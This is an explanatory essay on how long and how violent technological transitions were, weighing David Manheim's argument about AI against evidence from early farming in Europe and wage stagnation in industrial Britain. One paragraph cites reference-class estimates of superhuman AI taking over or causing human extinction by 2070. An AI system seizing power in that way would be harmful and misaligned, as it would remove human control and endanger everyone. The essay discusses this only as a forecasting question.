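# How the length and violence of technological transitions bear on the risks from advanced AI

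## What are the length and violence of a technological transition?

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology spreads and work, incomes and institutions adjust to it. Examples include the slow change from hunting and gathering to farming, and the spread of steam power and factories, first in Britain and then abroad. Changes of that size usually begin with what economists call a general-purpose technology, an invention that many trades can use. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish general-purpose technologies by how long their effect lasts. The light bulb raised output per hour while it spread, and then the gain levelled off, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps prompting further inventions.

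Three measures describe how people fared during a technological transition, as distinct from how much richer later generations became: length, depth and violence. Suppose a merchant opens a mill with power looms in a town that lives by hand weaving. Length is the time from a technology's first wide use until the groups it harmed, or their descendants, are clearly better off than before. If the weavers' grandchildren are the first in their families to live better than the weavers once did, the length is about fifty years. Depth is how far those groups' living standards fall, or fall behind output. For example, a weaver's pay might buy a third less than it did before the mill opened. Violence means the riots, repression, revolution and war that accompany the change, as when a crowd smashes the mill's looms and the magistrates send soldiers.

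This definition of length assumes that the bad period ends, and for some groups it never did. An essayist at Slow Boring, a newsletter on politics and policy, gives the example of ships able to cross the Atlantic. The conquest that followed destroyed Inca society, so the Inca had no long run in which things improved. Length can therefore be measured only for groups that survived.

Displacement is the loss of a job or trade because a machine or a cheaper source of supply replaces it. Productivity is output per hour of work. The real wage is pay measured by what it buys. If a weaver's money wage falls by a tenth while prices fall by a fifth, the real wage has risen by an eighth. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it is roughly the real wage divided by productivity. If output per hour doubles while the real wage rises by a tenth, a labour share of 60 per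 cent drops to 33 per cent. The workers are slightly better off than their parents, but their pay has grown far less than the economy, so depth has to include relative losses as well as absolute ones. Early industrial Britain went through a milder version of this in the decades that historians call Engels' pause, when output per worker rose much faster than real wages.

### Invention, adoption and adjustment

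People who call a technology "fast" may be referring to its invention, its adoption or society's adjustment to it. Invention speed is how quickly engineers create and improve the technology. Adoption speed is how quickly firms and people start using it. Adjustment speed is how quickly society makes the changes it requires, such as workers finding other trades, firms reorganising and legislatures rewriting laws.

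The distinction matters a lot in the debate over AI, largely because of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is best understood as "normal technology", comparable to electricity. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates their scheme with the law. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides diffusion into early adoption, which learning curves slow, and later adaptation, which requires organisations, laws and norms to change. He compares this to factories, which had to be reorganised before they benefited much from electric power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025)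 adds that a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them making much use of it. Its example of slow change is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

Economic history gives this picture some support. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, and that the effects of the first two took a long time to appear.

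The part of adjustment relevant to displaced workers is measured by the reallocation rate, the share of them who move to undisturbed work each year. If the rate is one in ten, about half of those who lost their trade in a given year still have not moved six years later. A transition hurts workers when adoption outpaces reallocation, so an invention displaces no one until it is used. A rival government, however, may be alarmed by the invention itself, long before any factory installs it.

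### The argument that history is not reassuring

A common answer to worries about AI is that technology has always produced winners and losers and has always improved the world in the end. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, the forecaster David Manheim agrees that technology has improved the world but objects that this answer skips the transition. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI is normal technology. He says the fair comparison is then with the largest normal technologies of the past, and that most of the people they directly affected ended up worse off.

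On his account, farming brought more food, followed by around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought jobs and cheap goods, followed by something like a century of disease and early death in the growing towns. He expects AI's harmful phase to be much shorter, perhaps a single terrible year, but it could still be severe. He mentions mass unemployment, riots and the collapse of governments, and at worst biological weapons or nuclear war.

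AI seems to be doing more good than harm at present, but Manheim regards this as very weak evidence, because the first effects of farming and industry were pleasant too and the harm came from second-order effects. Manheim also explains why some technologies hurt before they help. Those that change production or coordination, as AI plainly does, or that give some groups more power, tend at first to benefit people who are already powerful, at other people's expense.

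Manheim draws a modest forecast from this about a world that by 2040 has artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and where enthusiasts for such technology agree things have turned out at least moderately well. He puts the odds at two to one that people in that world will also widely agree that AI was clearly harmful for some period on the way. He says he could be wrong if the bad period lasts only weeks, or if a well-behaved superintelligence arrives so quickly that it provides everyone with an income before it takes their jobs.

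### How much two cases can show

Manheim admits that the cases are very few and differ greatly. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for estimating a rate from a few observations, adds one to the number of harmful transitions and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. With two harmful transitions out of two, the estimated chance that the next will be harmful is three in four, close to Manheim's own odds. Adding vaccines and sanitation as two transitions that went well lowers the estimate to one half. The rule also assumes that every case has the same underlying chance of harm, which is hardly true of farming and the steam engine.

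The prediction about length is even weaker. The harmful phase shortened a hundredfold, from ten thousand years to one hundred, and another hundredfold drop gives one year, which seems to be the source of the single terrible year. But any two points fit a line, and this one leaves out a case. Manheim's own list of transformations puts electricity, computing and telecommunications after the factory, and he gives no length for their harmful phase. One commenter on the post thought electrification had gone much more smoothly than industrialisation, and Manheim conceded that the point was arguable.

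To widen the evidence, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and it added writing and metallurgy to the three already mentioned. He then asked whether one could plausibly argue that each had been a net loss, in the near term, for most of the people it immediately affected. He calls this question leading, and reports that when he worded it neutrally, ChatGPT listed only benefits. The answers show that one can argue the case for all five, but they are not evidence that the case is right.

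The small numbers reflect what philosophers call the reference class problem. The chance of a single event is estimated from how often similar events turned out a certain way, but every event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies differ between them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe this as an obstruction to estimating any individual probability. Manheim, in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), gives the example of Tesla's share price, which had spent 90 per cent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000 and then stood at $1,800. The past year was a useless guide, and so was the record of other car companies. Manheim concluded that the choice of class depends on a prior model of how the world works, and that a forecaster should consult several classes.

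The choice of reference class has a large effect here. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, considers the great advances of the last two hundred years and finds no widespread job losses or social instability. Kishtainy similarly notes that two centuries of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. The economist Diane Coyle (2024) looks at much the same history and concludes that technical advances rarely raise living standards at once and often cause profound disruption. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because unemployment can stay level over two centuries even if one generation of weavers is ruined, as employment recovers when their children take other jobs. Crafts poses a harder problem for Manheim, because he denies that the first Industrial Revolution is a template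 for a general-purpose technology doing major damage to workers' living standards. If he is right, one of the two cases is in doubt.

AI may also be comparable to neither electricity nor steam. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that some writers used "transformative AI" for a change on the scale of electricity and others for something far more drastic. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes the possibility that AI is a general-purpose technology, whose effects history suggests will be gradual and staggered, from the possibility that it is a revolutionary technology. Manheim himself raises the second possibility when he asks whether the right comparison is the arrival of a cleverer species.

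Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gives starting estimates of the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. They range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the reference class and on how one combines the cases. The high figures rely on what newly capable species have done to others, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff still sees some use in the exercise, since it at least shows which comparison a worried or a relaxed person must be relying on. Manheim's argument is useful in the same way, and it is strong for someone who already believes that AI will reorganise production as thoroughly as the factory did.

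### Vaccines and sanitation

Manheim makes an exception to his pattern for vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which he thinks helped immediately and kept helping. The historical record supports him on vaccines. In early 1899, as smallpox spread across Puerto Rico, the new American authorities set out to vaccinate everyone. *An Example of Compulsory Vaccination* (1902) reports that they carried out 860,000 vaccinations by July in a population of about 960,000. Smallpox deaths had averaged 621 a year, but over the following two and a half years they averaged two. The article is a piece of advocacy, and epidemics can also end by themselves, but it is hard to explain such a large and lasting drop without vaccination.

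The same thing happened more slowly in Sweden. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* (Silfverdal, 2026) reports that smallpox vaccine reached 13 per cent of newborns in 1801–1805 and 44 per cent in 1811–1816, when it became compulsory. A nineteenth-century article, *Protection from Small-Pox by Means of Vaccination and Re-Vaccination*, gives 2,050 smallpox deaths a year per million Swedes in the decades before the vaccine and 158 in the forty years after. Other things were improving too, and a Swedish bishop of the time credited the country's growing population to "the peace, the vaccine and the potatoes". Still, there is no sign that things got worse before they got better.

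Even so, vaccination was not always introduced peacefully. In Rio de Janeiro in November 1904, a law making smallpox vaccination compulsory set off several days of fighting between residents and government agents, in which about thirty people died. *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil* treats the revolt as a classic case of vaccine resistance. Anger at the city's rebuilding programme also fed it. The violence of a transition evidently does not always match its depth, since a technology that is good for nearly everyone may still cause a riot if a government forces it on people who distrust it.

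Sanitation is a less clear exception than Manheim suggests. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, studied the largest English cities outside London and estimated that sewers alone explain about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths between 1880 and 1909, with clean water adding to their effect. They also report wide disagreement among other researchers, one of whom credits public investment with up to 60 per cent of the improvement in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900, while two others find no clear link. Mid-century reformers cleared waste from the streets by emptying it into rivers, and *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* explains that the towns quickest to build sewers may therefore have contaminated their own drinking water. Sanitation thus looks like a small transition with a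 harmful phase of its own.

The exceptions weaken the claim that large technologies in general cause harm at first. They don't rule out the narrower claim that technologies that rearrange work and power do so, but Manheim drew that boundary after seeing which technologies had gone well. AI falls on both sides of it, since the same systems may discover drugs and replace clerks.

### Why a shorter bad period can do more harm

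Length alone is a poor guide to how much people suffer. A rough measure of total harm multiplies the number of people affected by their average loss and by the years it lasts. If ten million people lose a tenth of their income for fifty years, the total loss is 50 million person-years of income. If a billion people lose a fifth of theirs for three years, the total is 600 million, twelve times as much, but each person loses a little over half a year's income rather than five years' worth. Which transition was worse therefore depends partly on whether one compares total harm or harm per person.

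By the same arithmetic, a faster transition is not always worse. If a transition runs a hundred times faster, it does more total harm only when its depth multiplied by the number of people affected rises more than a hundredfold. That is a demanding condition, though the number of people alone could meet it, since Britain had around twenty million people in 1840 and the world now has more than eight billion. A short slump is also easier to bridge with savings or public money than a long one. But some losses do not depend on how long the transition lasts. A month-long war can kill people whom no later prosperity will compensate, and a government that falls in a bad year may not return when conditions improve.

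Commenters on Manheim's post objected to the accounting for a different reason. Farming supported far more people, so by 1000 AD there may have been more people living well than had been alive before it began, even if the average person was worse off. Manheim answered that this is little comfort to people now alive who face a worse life. Depth, as defined above, covers only the groups who go through the change, not the additional people it makes possible.

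We need evidence on several questions. Did the first farmers and the first factory workers really end up worse off, for how long, and compared with whom? Did people riot or rebel because of machines, hunger, or the lack of a vote? Does a quick transition hurt workers more than a slow one that displaces just as many? One commenter argued that modern institutions can now manage a shock that would have wrecked an earlier society, as Norway managed its oil, and Manheim agreed that regulation had stopped the worst abuses of industry. So have cushioning policies, the public or negotiated measures meant to soften a transition for those it harms, worked where governments tried them? For AI, how quickly are firms really adopting it, could a sudden lead in it push rival states towards war, and does haste make its developers careless?

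## What did the coming of farming do to those who lived through it?

Farming is the older of Manheim's two main cases and, in his account, had the longest harmful phase. People in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land between the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, began to grow crops and herd animals about 12,000 years ago. Farming spread from there, and people in other parts of the world began farming independently. It reached Britain and southern Scandinavia only around 4000 BC. Archaeologists call the age of a region's first farmers the Neolithic, and Europe's last foragers before it Mesolithic. The first farmers left no written records, so the evidence about their health and safety comes mostly from their skeletons.

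### Reading health and violence from bones

Adult height is a common measure of past health, because a child who often goes hungry or falls ill grows less. Researchers estimate height from the lengths of the long bones in the arms and legs, using a formula for each sex. They also look for damage from childhood illness. A serious illness while the adult teeth are forming leaves a groove of thin enamel. Infection or poor diet can make the bone marrow expand, which leaves small pores in the skull and the roofs of the eye sockets.

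Height has a weakness as a measure because tall parents tend to have tall children. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, note that genes account for about 80 per cent of the differences in height within many modern populations. Large migrations also changed who lived in prehistoric Europe, so the farmers there may have been shorter than the foragers because of their ancestry rather than their diet.

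Tooth and bone damage can also mislead because of what specialists call the osteological paradox. Lesions take time to form, so only people who survive an illness for a while develop them. Suppose an infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the poor village it kills 60 within weeks, before their bones react, and the 40 survivors carry lesions for life. In the healthy village it kills ten, and the 90 survivors carry lesions. An archaeologist who digs up both cemeteries will find lesions on 40 per cent of the skeletons from the poor village and 90 per cent of those from the healthy one.

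McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, review more than thirty years of attempts to deal with this problem. Many researchers mention the paradox and then carry on as before. A better approach is to compare the ages at which people with and without lesions died. Among the Ancestral Puebloans of the American Southwest, people with grooved enamel had a higher risk of death, which fits the usual view that lesions indicate poor health. In medieval London, people with active bone lesions died sooner than their peers, but people with healed ones lived longer, so healed lesions there were more a sign of survival.

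To measure violence, researchers mostly count skull fractures above the line where a hat brim would sit, because blows tend to land above it and injuries from accidental falls tend to occur below it. If the edges of the fracture have healed, the victim survived. The count misses a lot of violence, including wounds that never reach bone. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of nineteenth-century arrow wounds in which only a third of the arrows hit bone.

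### How much shorter were the first farmers?

In earlier comparisons of skeletons, the first farmers of western Europe were about ten centimetres shorter than the foragers who preceded them. Marciniak's team tried to separate the effects of food and illness on height from those of ancestry by using height and DNA from the same people. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, including 23 foragers, 46 Neolithic farmers and 98 people who lived later. For each person they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants on height, as estimated from living Europeans. They then compared the person's actual height with the height predicted from the score.

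The foragers were on average 2.0 centimetres taller than predicted and the Neolithic farmers 1.9 centimetres shorter, a gap of 3.8 centimetres (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Later people slowly made up the loss. Relative to prediction, Copper Age people were 2.0 centimetres taller than the Neolithic farmers, Bronze Age people 2.7 and Iron Age people 3.3, though the Iron Age figure comes from seven skeletons.

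The method only partly corrects for ancestry, because the score explained just 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, which chance alone would produce about one time in eight. They think this second test overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still advise caution. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) covered 659 people from across western Eurasia, nearly four times as many as Marciniak's study. It found Neolithic groups only modestly shorter than Mesolithic ones, and attributed at least part of the difference to genes. As the methods have improved, the estimated loss of height in Europe has fallen from ten centimetres to four or less.

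The lesions are harder to interpret. Of the 18 Neolithic skeletons that Marciniak's team could fully check, 14 had at least one sign of childhood stress, but so did 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, by which time height had largely recovered. Either Bronze Age children were sicker than their height suggests, or more of them lived long enough for their illnesses to leave lesions.

Recovery was slow wherever researchers have traced it. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe, describes growth that suffered and then improved gradually over six thousand years. Milk helped in some places. *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (Western University, 2023) reports on a comparison of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites, which showed that bodies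 grew larger between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago in regions where people evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. In the sample of Micó Pérez and colleagues, the gene variant for that ability raised height by a fifth of a standard deviation, or a little over a centimetre. A gene variant needs many generations to spread, so this part of the recovery could not have been quick.

### Why more food did not mean better-fed people

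Land planted with grain feeds far more people than the same land does through hunting and gathering. The extra food did not make people bigger and healthier, mostly because it went to raising more children. Foragers on the move can carry only a few small children, whereas settled families can have them closer together. Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers, with births equal to deaths, and farming then quadruples the food. At first everyone eats well, fewer children die, and the population grows by 1 per cent a year. After about 140 years the valley holds 400 people, each with the same ration a forager once had. Growth stops when hunger and disease push deaths back up to the number of births.

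The farmers may even end up worse off than the foragers. In a population of constant size, the average length of life equals the number of people divided by the number of births a year. If there is one birth a year for every 30 people, the average life lasts 30 years. If settled mothers have more children, raising the rate to one birth for every 25 people, the average life must drop to 25 years once growth stops. Larger families can shorten lives in the long run even if harvests don't fall.

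Diets also changed. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), a review of the evidence on growth, attributes the loss of height to a higher risk of famine and a narrower range of nutrients, though it notes a few places where height did not fall. Uzoigwe (2026), in *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, suggests that farmers lacked the vitamin D that foragers had got from their food, but has not yet tested the idea. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) attributes the loss of height to how the body divides its energy between growth and its other needs. On that view, farmers may have lost some height because they bore more children and fought more infections.

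Settling down also brought more infection, as people in crowded villages lived among their own waste and their animals. According to *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* (2026), DNA from pathogens that pass from animals to people first appears in human remains about 6,500 years ago and peaks about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after the first herds. *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture* (2025) tracks a gene variant that protects against some viruses. Almost no one in Europe carried it before 8,000 years ago, but 2,000 years later it made up 37 per cent of copies of that gene. Migration can also spread a variant, but if natural selection caused most of this increase, many people without the variant died young or left fewer children.

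Finally, farmers could store food, and other people could take it. A forager who makes a big kill has to share it or let it rot. A farmer can clear land, build up livestock and leave both to heirs, so differences in wealth can widen from one generation to the next. Rulers could tax that wealth. *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) describes Bronze Age farmers sinking into poverty as yields declined and more of the economy passed into private hands, while merchants who lent money and collected taxes grew rich.

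If more births absorbed the gains from better technology, then better technology should go with denser populations but not taller people. *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026) reports that pattern among 18,457 adults from 783 sites in Europe and Asia. Height is a crude measure of living standards, and the comparison cannot prove causation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each improvement in farming left people better fed. Some historians think population growth also contributed to stagnant wages in early industrial Britain.

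### Booms and collapses

*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023), which draws on counts of settlements and occupied sites, finds that in most regions population rose sharply after the first farmers arrived and then declined within a few hundred years. Further booms and busts followed, although the overall trend was upward.

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) estimates population change in two ways. The first uses the share of young people in cemeteries, which is high when birth rates are high. The second adds up radiocarbon dates from a region, on the assumption that more people leave more material to date. By the cemetery measure, the Mesolithic population was roughly stable over the long run, and growth began with farming. There are too few cemeteries to prove a later fall on their own, but the radiocarbon dates show a statistically significant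 collapse.

Other archaeologists disagree. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) estimates population densities for Central Europe and southern Scandinavia and finds that they rose continuously, with no steep drop afterwards. Indirect estimates like these depend on which sites people have excavated, so the dispute is likely to last.

*Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) gives more direct evidence for one place, analysing 132 genomes from a collective tomb at Bury, near Paris. Burials there stopped around 3000 BC, and when they resumed, the dead came from a largely different population that had moved up from the south. The genomes also contain traces of several infectious diseases. Disease may have emptied the area, but it could also have struck a population already declining for some other reason.

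### When the violence came

Fibiger and colleagues compiled skull injuries from 2,363 Neolithic people in six parts of north-western Europe. The share of people with injuries ranged from 7.4 per cent in France to 16.9 per cent in Denmark, and the six regional rates average 11 per cent. The rates for unhealed injuries, which were probably fatal, average about 3 per cent.

These rates may well be too low. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe* (2023) re-examines a rock shelter in northern Spain where an older count had found skull injuries on 12 per cent of people. The new count covers the whole body and includes 77 injuries not recorded before. By this count, 23 per cent of 338 people were hurt, and most of the injured were men.

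The worst episodes of violence happened in Central Europe. The first farmers there, whom archaeologists call the *Linearbandkeramik* after their banded pottery, lived from about 5600 to 4900 BC. Most of their cemeteries contain few victims of violence, but just before 5000 BC attackers seem to have wiped out whole villages. At three of the massacre sites, few of the dead are young women, most likely because the attackers carried them off. At Halberstadt in Germany, according to *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma* (2018), nearly all the dead were men from elsewhere whose killers had struck them on the back of the head. These massacres came several centuries after farming began in the region.

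The delay was much longer in the Middle East. Baten and colleagues examined records of 3,539 skeletons from seven countries and found injuries from weapons or blows to the head on 9.1 per cent. The rate was low in the Neolithic and peaked between 4500 and 3300 BC, more than five thousand years after people there began to farm. The first towns and rudimentary states appeared in that period, and Baten's team suggest that crowding and inequality brought conflicts that those states were too weak to settle. The rate fell over the next 1,800 years as rulers built courts and wrote law codes, even though inequality kept rising. It climbed again after 1500 BC, amid drought, collapsing states and expanding empires. The early figures may not represent the whole region, because 1,078 of the 1,186 oldest skeletons come from Turkey. The oldest group also mixes a few foragers with the farmers, so we can't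 tell from it whether farming itself changed the level of violence.

Whether farming made life more violent depends on how violent foragers were, which scholars have debated for decades. The "doves" hold that war became common only after farming and the rise of states, while the "hawks" think it pervaded prehistory. Killing is certainly older than farming. According to *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in arcaheology* (2026), nine skulls about 430,000 years old from Sima de los Huesos in Spain bear wounds from around the time of death.

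The best figure for the view that foragers were less violent than farmers comes from Mesolithic Europe. Researchers have attributed 46 skull injuries to violence in roughly 2,000 burials there, a rate of 2.3 per cent. But no one knows how many of those burials still had a usable skull. If only one in four did, the rate would be about 9 per cent, and most of the contrast with the farmers would disappear. Fibiger's team reply that British Neolithic remains are also badly broken up and still show far more injuries.

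Later foragers also suffered violence. On the Baltic island of Gotland, 12 of 116 adults from a people who had partly returned to hunting and fishing had skull injuries, about the same share as among Swedish farmers. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (2023) finds marks of violence on 10 of 70 people from one late period in northern Chile. But farming was already widespread when both groups lived, so they are poor evidence for a world without it.

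Foragers probably did often kill one another, as some scholars argue. The massacres are stronger evidence that violence changed with farming, because small, scattered bands could move away and were seldom caught as a whole community. Crowding seems to explain more of the violence than farming itself. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025) covers 7,983 adults over 10,000 years in the Central Andes and finds less violence where people had more room and the climate was steady.

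### What the case suggests about speed

Measured by height, the harmful phase in Europe lasted between three and six thousand years, which is shorter than Manheim's ten thousand but still more than a hundred generations. If farmers lost four centimetres over three centuries, each generation was about three millimetres shorter than its parents, and nobody would have noticed. The transition was slow enough to give people plenty of time to adjust, but it still harmed them.

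The change came faster for some people than for others. Farmers crossed Central Europe to the Paris Basin in about three hundred years, and a band of foragers could have seen newcomers clear its valley within a lifetime. Many of those foragers left few descendants, so we can learn little about what happened to them by comparing average heights before and after farming arrived.

The slowness of the change may have been part of the problem. If the food supply quadruples over a thousand years, it grows by about 0.14 per cent a year, and a well-fed population can easily keep pace. If it quadruples in twenty years, it grows by about 7 per cent a year, which no human population can match, so people eat better for at least a few generations. People in rich countries today have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did, so population growth no longer cancels the gains from a new technology.

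## Why did British workers gain so little from early industry?

Industry changed Britain much faster than farming had changed Europe. Between the 1760s and the 1850s machines took over cotton spinning and weaving, and steam engines spread from mines to mills and railways. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Yet for several decades an ordinary worker's pay bought little more than the previous generation's had. This was Engels' pause, named after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that English industrialists were growing rich on their workers' misery. Historians still disagree about how long the pause lasted, who received the gains that workers missed, and how much of it machines caused.

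### Allen's explanation

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) gave the name "Engels' pause" to the period of early British industrialisation when real wages lagged behind output per worker. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Real wages were flat between 1800 and 1830, as the famous inventions of the previous century came into wide enough use to affect the whole economy. By Allen's estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40.

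Allen traces the pause to a shortage of capital, in which he includes houses, streets and canals as well as mills and machines. If a new technique lets a spinner do the work of two, she counts as two units of labour, so better techniques affect the economy much as extra workers would. But each extra worker needed equipment and housing, and more labour could hardly make up for a lack of either. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other, and Allen estimates it at about 0.2. At that value, a 5 per cent fall in capital per unit of labour raises the return on capital by about 25 per cent relative to the pay for a unit of labour. At an elasticity of 1, the rise would be only 5 per cent, and the division of income between capital and labour would stay the same. British workers therefore supplied more units of labour but earned less for each, and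 for about thirty years the two effects cancelled out, leaving wages flat.

In Allen's account, the pause in wage growth ended because owners reinvested their profits. Working families saved almost nothing, while landlords saved about 14 per cent of their income and capitalists about 20 per cent. In 1790 rents made up about 20 per cent of national income and profits 24 per cent, so the country saved 0.14 × 20 + 0.20 × 24, or 7.6 per cent of its income. By 1850 rents had fallen to about 10 per cent and profits had grown to 42 per cent, so saving rose to 9.8 per cent. The extra saving paid for more building and machinery. Around the middle of the century the stock of capital caught up with what the new techniques required, and wages began to rise with productivity.

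Allen tested this by building a model of the economy and setting it to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model also reproduced the timing of the changes between those years, which he had not built in. When he removed faster technical progress, there was no growth and no change in inequality. When he removed population growth instead, the economy grew and the pause in wage growth disappeared, because owners no longer had to house and equip so many new workers. But population growth alone could not have caused the pause, since the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose. This account is coherent, but it is only as reliable as the wage and output figures that the model fits.

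### Who received the gains?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output. Using Allen's own method, he calculates that output per worker rose by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and the newer estimates give almost the same figure. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from an older price index, and Allen's preferred index gives 18 per cent. Both corrections narrow the gap between the growth of output per worker and the growth of wages.

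Crafts's main objection concerns what "real wage" means. Suppose a mill pays its workers the same money wage for twenty years, while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The workers live no better, because they spend their wages mostly on food and rent, but each worker's wage is now worth twice as much cloth. Economists distinguish the consumption wage, which is pay measured by what workers buy, from the product wage, which is pay measured by what they make. The "real wage" in the earlier sections is the consumption wage, which determines living standards, but the labour share depends on the product wage.

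Newer price data allowed Crafts to calculate the product wage, which Allen could not do. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 per cent, the product wage by 40 per cent and the consumption wage by 27 per cent. The labour share was 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 49 per cent. Between 1770 and 1860, the profit share rose from 17 to 31 per cent, while the share going to land rents fell from 22 to 9 per cent. On these figures, capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

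Productivity also grew slowly, so there was less new income to share. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, and steam power contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only about 13 per cent of workers. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) cites slow productivity growth, along with war debt and bad harvests, to argue that people who use the pause in wage growth as a warning about AI have misread history.

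Crafts's figures still show the pause. Between 1790 and 1830 the consumption wage rose by less than 5 per cent, while output per worker rose by about 20 per cent. If the labour share held up, the gap must come from prices. British goods, above all cotton cloth, became cheaper, and foreigners bought much of the cloth. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by more than 40 per cent between 1801 and 1840. If Crafts is right, Engels was correct that workers gained little for decades but wrong about where the rest of the gains went.

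### Four measures of pay

Estimates of how much real pay rose between 1780 and 1840 range from 12 to 46.5 per cent. Charles Feinstein's estimate, which Allen revised, is the lowest. Gregory Clark's is the highest, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's falls in between.

| Series | What it measures | Rise in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Average earnings of manual workers, divided by the cost of living | 12% |
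| Allen | Feinstein's earnings, divided by a revised cost of living | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Yearly income of workers on annual contracts | 35% |
| Clark | Clark's own wage series, divided by his own cost of living | 46.5% |

Feinstein and Clark mostly agree about money wages but differ about prices, especially after the wars with France ended in 1815, and the price of bread matters most. Clark estimated it from the price of wheat because he feared that bakers had let the quality of bread slip. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf, whose quality was fixed by law. Clark also assumed at first that bread took 18.5 per cent of a working family's spending, based partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, while Allen allowed 28.5 per cent for bread and flour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, review the dispute and prefer Allen's index, although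 they note that Clark's figures for rent and clothing are better than Feinstein's and that Clark later gave bread more weight. Their preference seems right, since the recorded price of a standard loaf is better evidence than an estimate from the price of wheat.

Clark also estimates that output per person grew much more slowly than other historians think, by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with Crafts's earlier estimate of 73 per cent. On Clark's figures, wages grew fast while output grew slowly, so workers were the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen objects that Clark overestimated national income in 1801, and so underestimated later growth, because he used rents from newly let property, which rise ahead of average rents during inflation.

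Most wage series record daily pay, which historians convert to yearly income by assuming a fixed number of working days. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate yearly income without that assumption. They find that the working year lengthened a great deal, so part of the rise in income on their measure represents extra work. A labourer who goes from 250 to 300 days a year at the same daily rate earns a fifth more but loses fifty days of rest. Other historians doubt that the working year lengthened so much. Allen concedes that a longer year would also inflate the productivity figures, because output per worker rises when people work more days.

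The series show different total gains in real pay, but they are similar for much of the period. By all the main price indices, average real pay barely rose before the 1810s, and historians broadly agree that it grew steadily from the later 1830s. They disagree mostly about the twenty years in between.

### Population, war and the price of bread

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the pause in wage growth to the growing number of workers. It estimates that the Black Death cut England's population by about a third. Wages rose afterwards because each surviving worker had more land to work with. The size of that rise shows how strongly wages respond to the number of workers, so any change in wages that the number of workers and the amount of capital do not explain must come from productivity.

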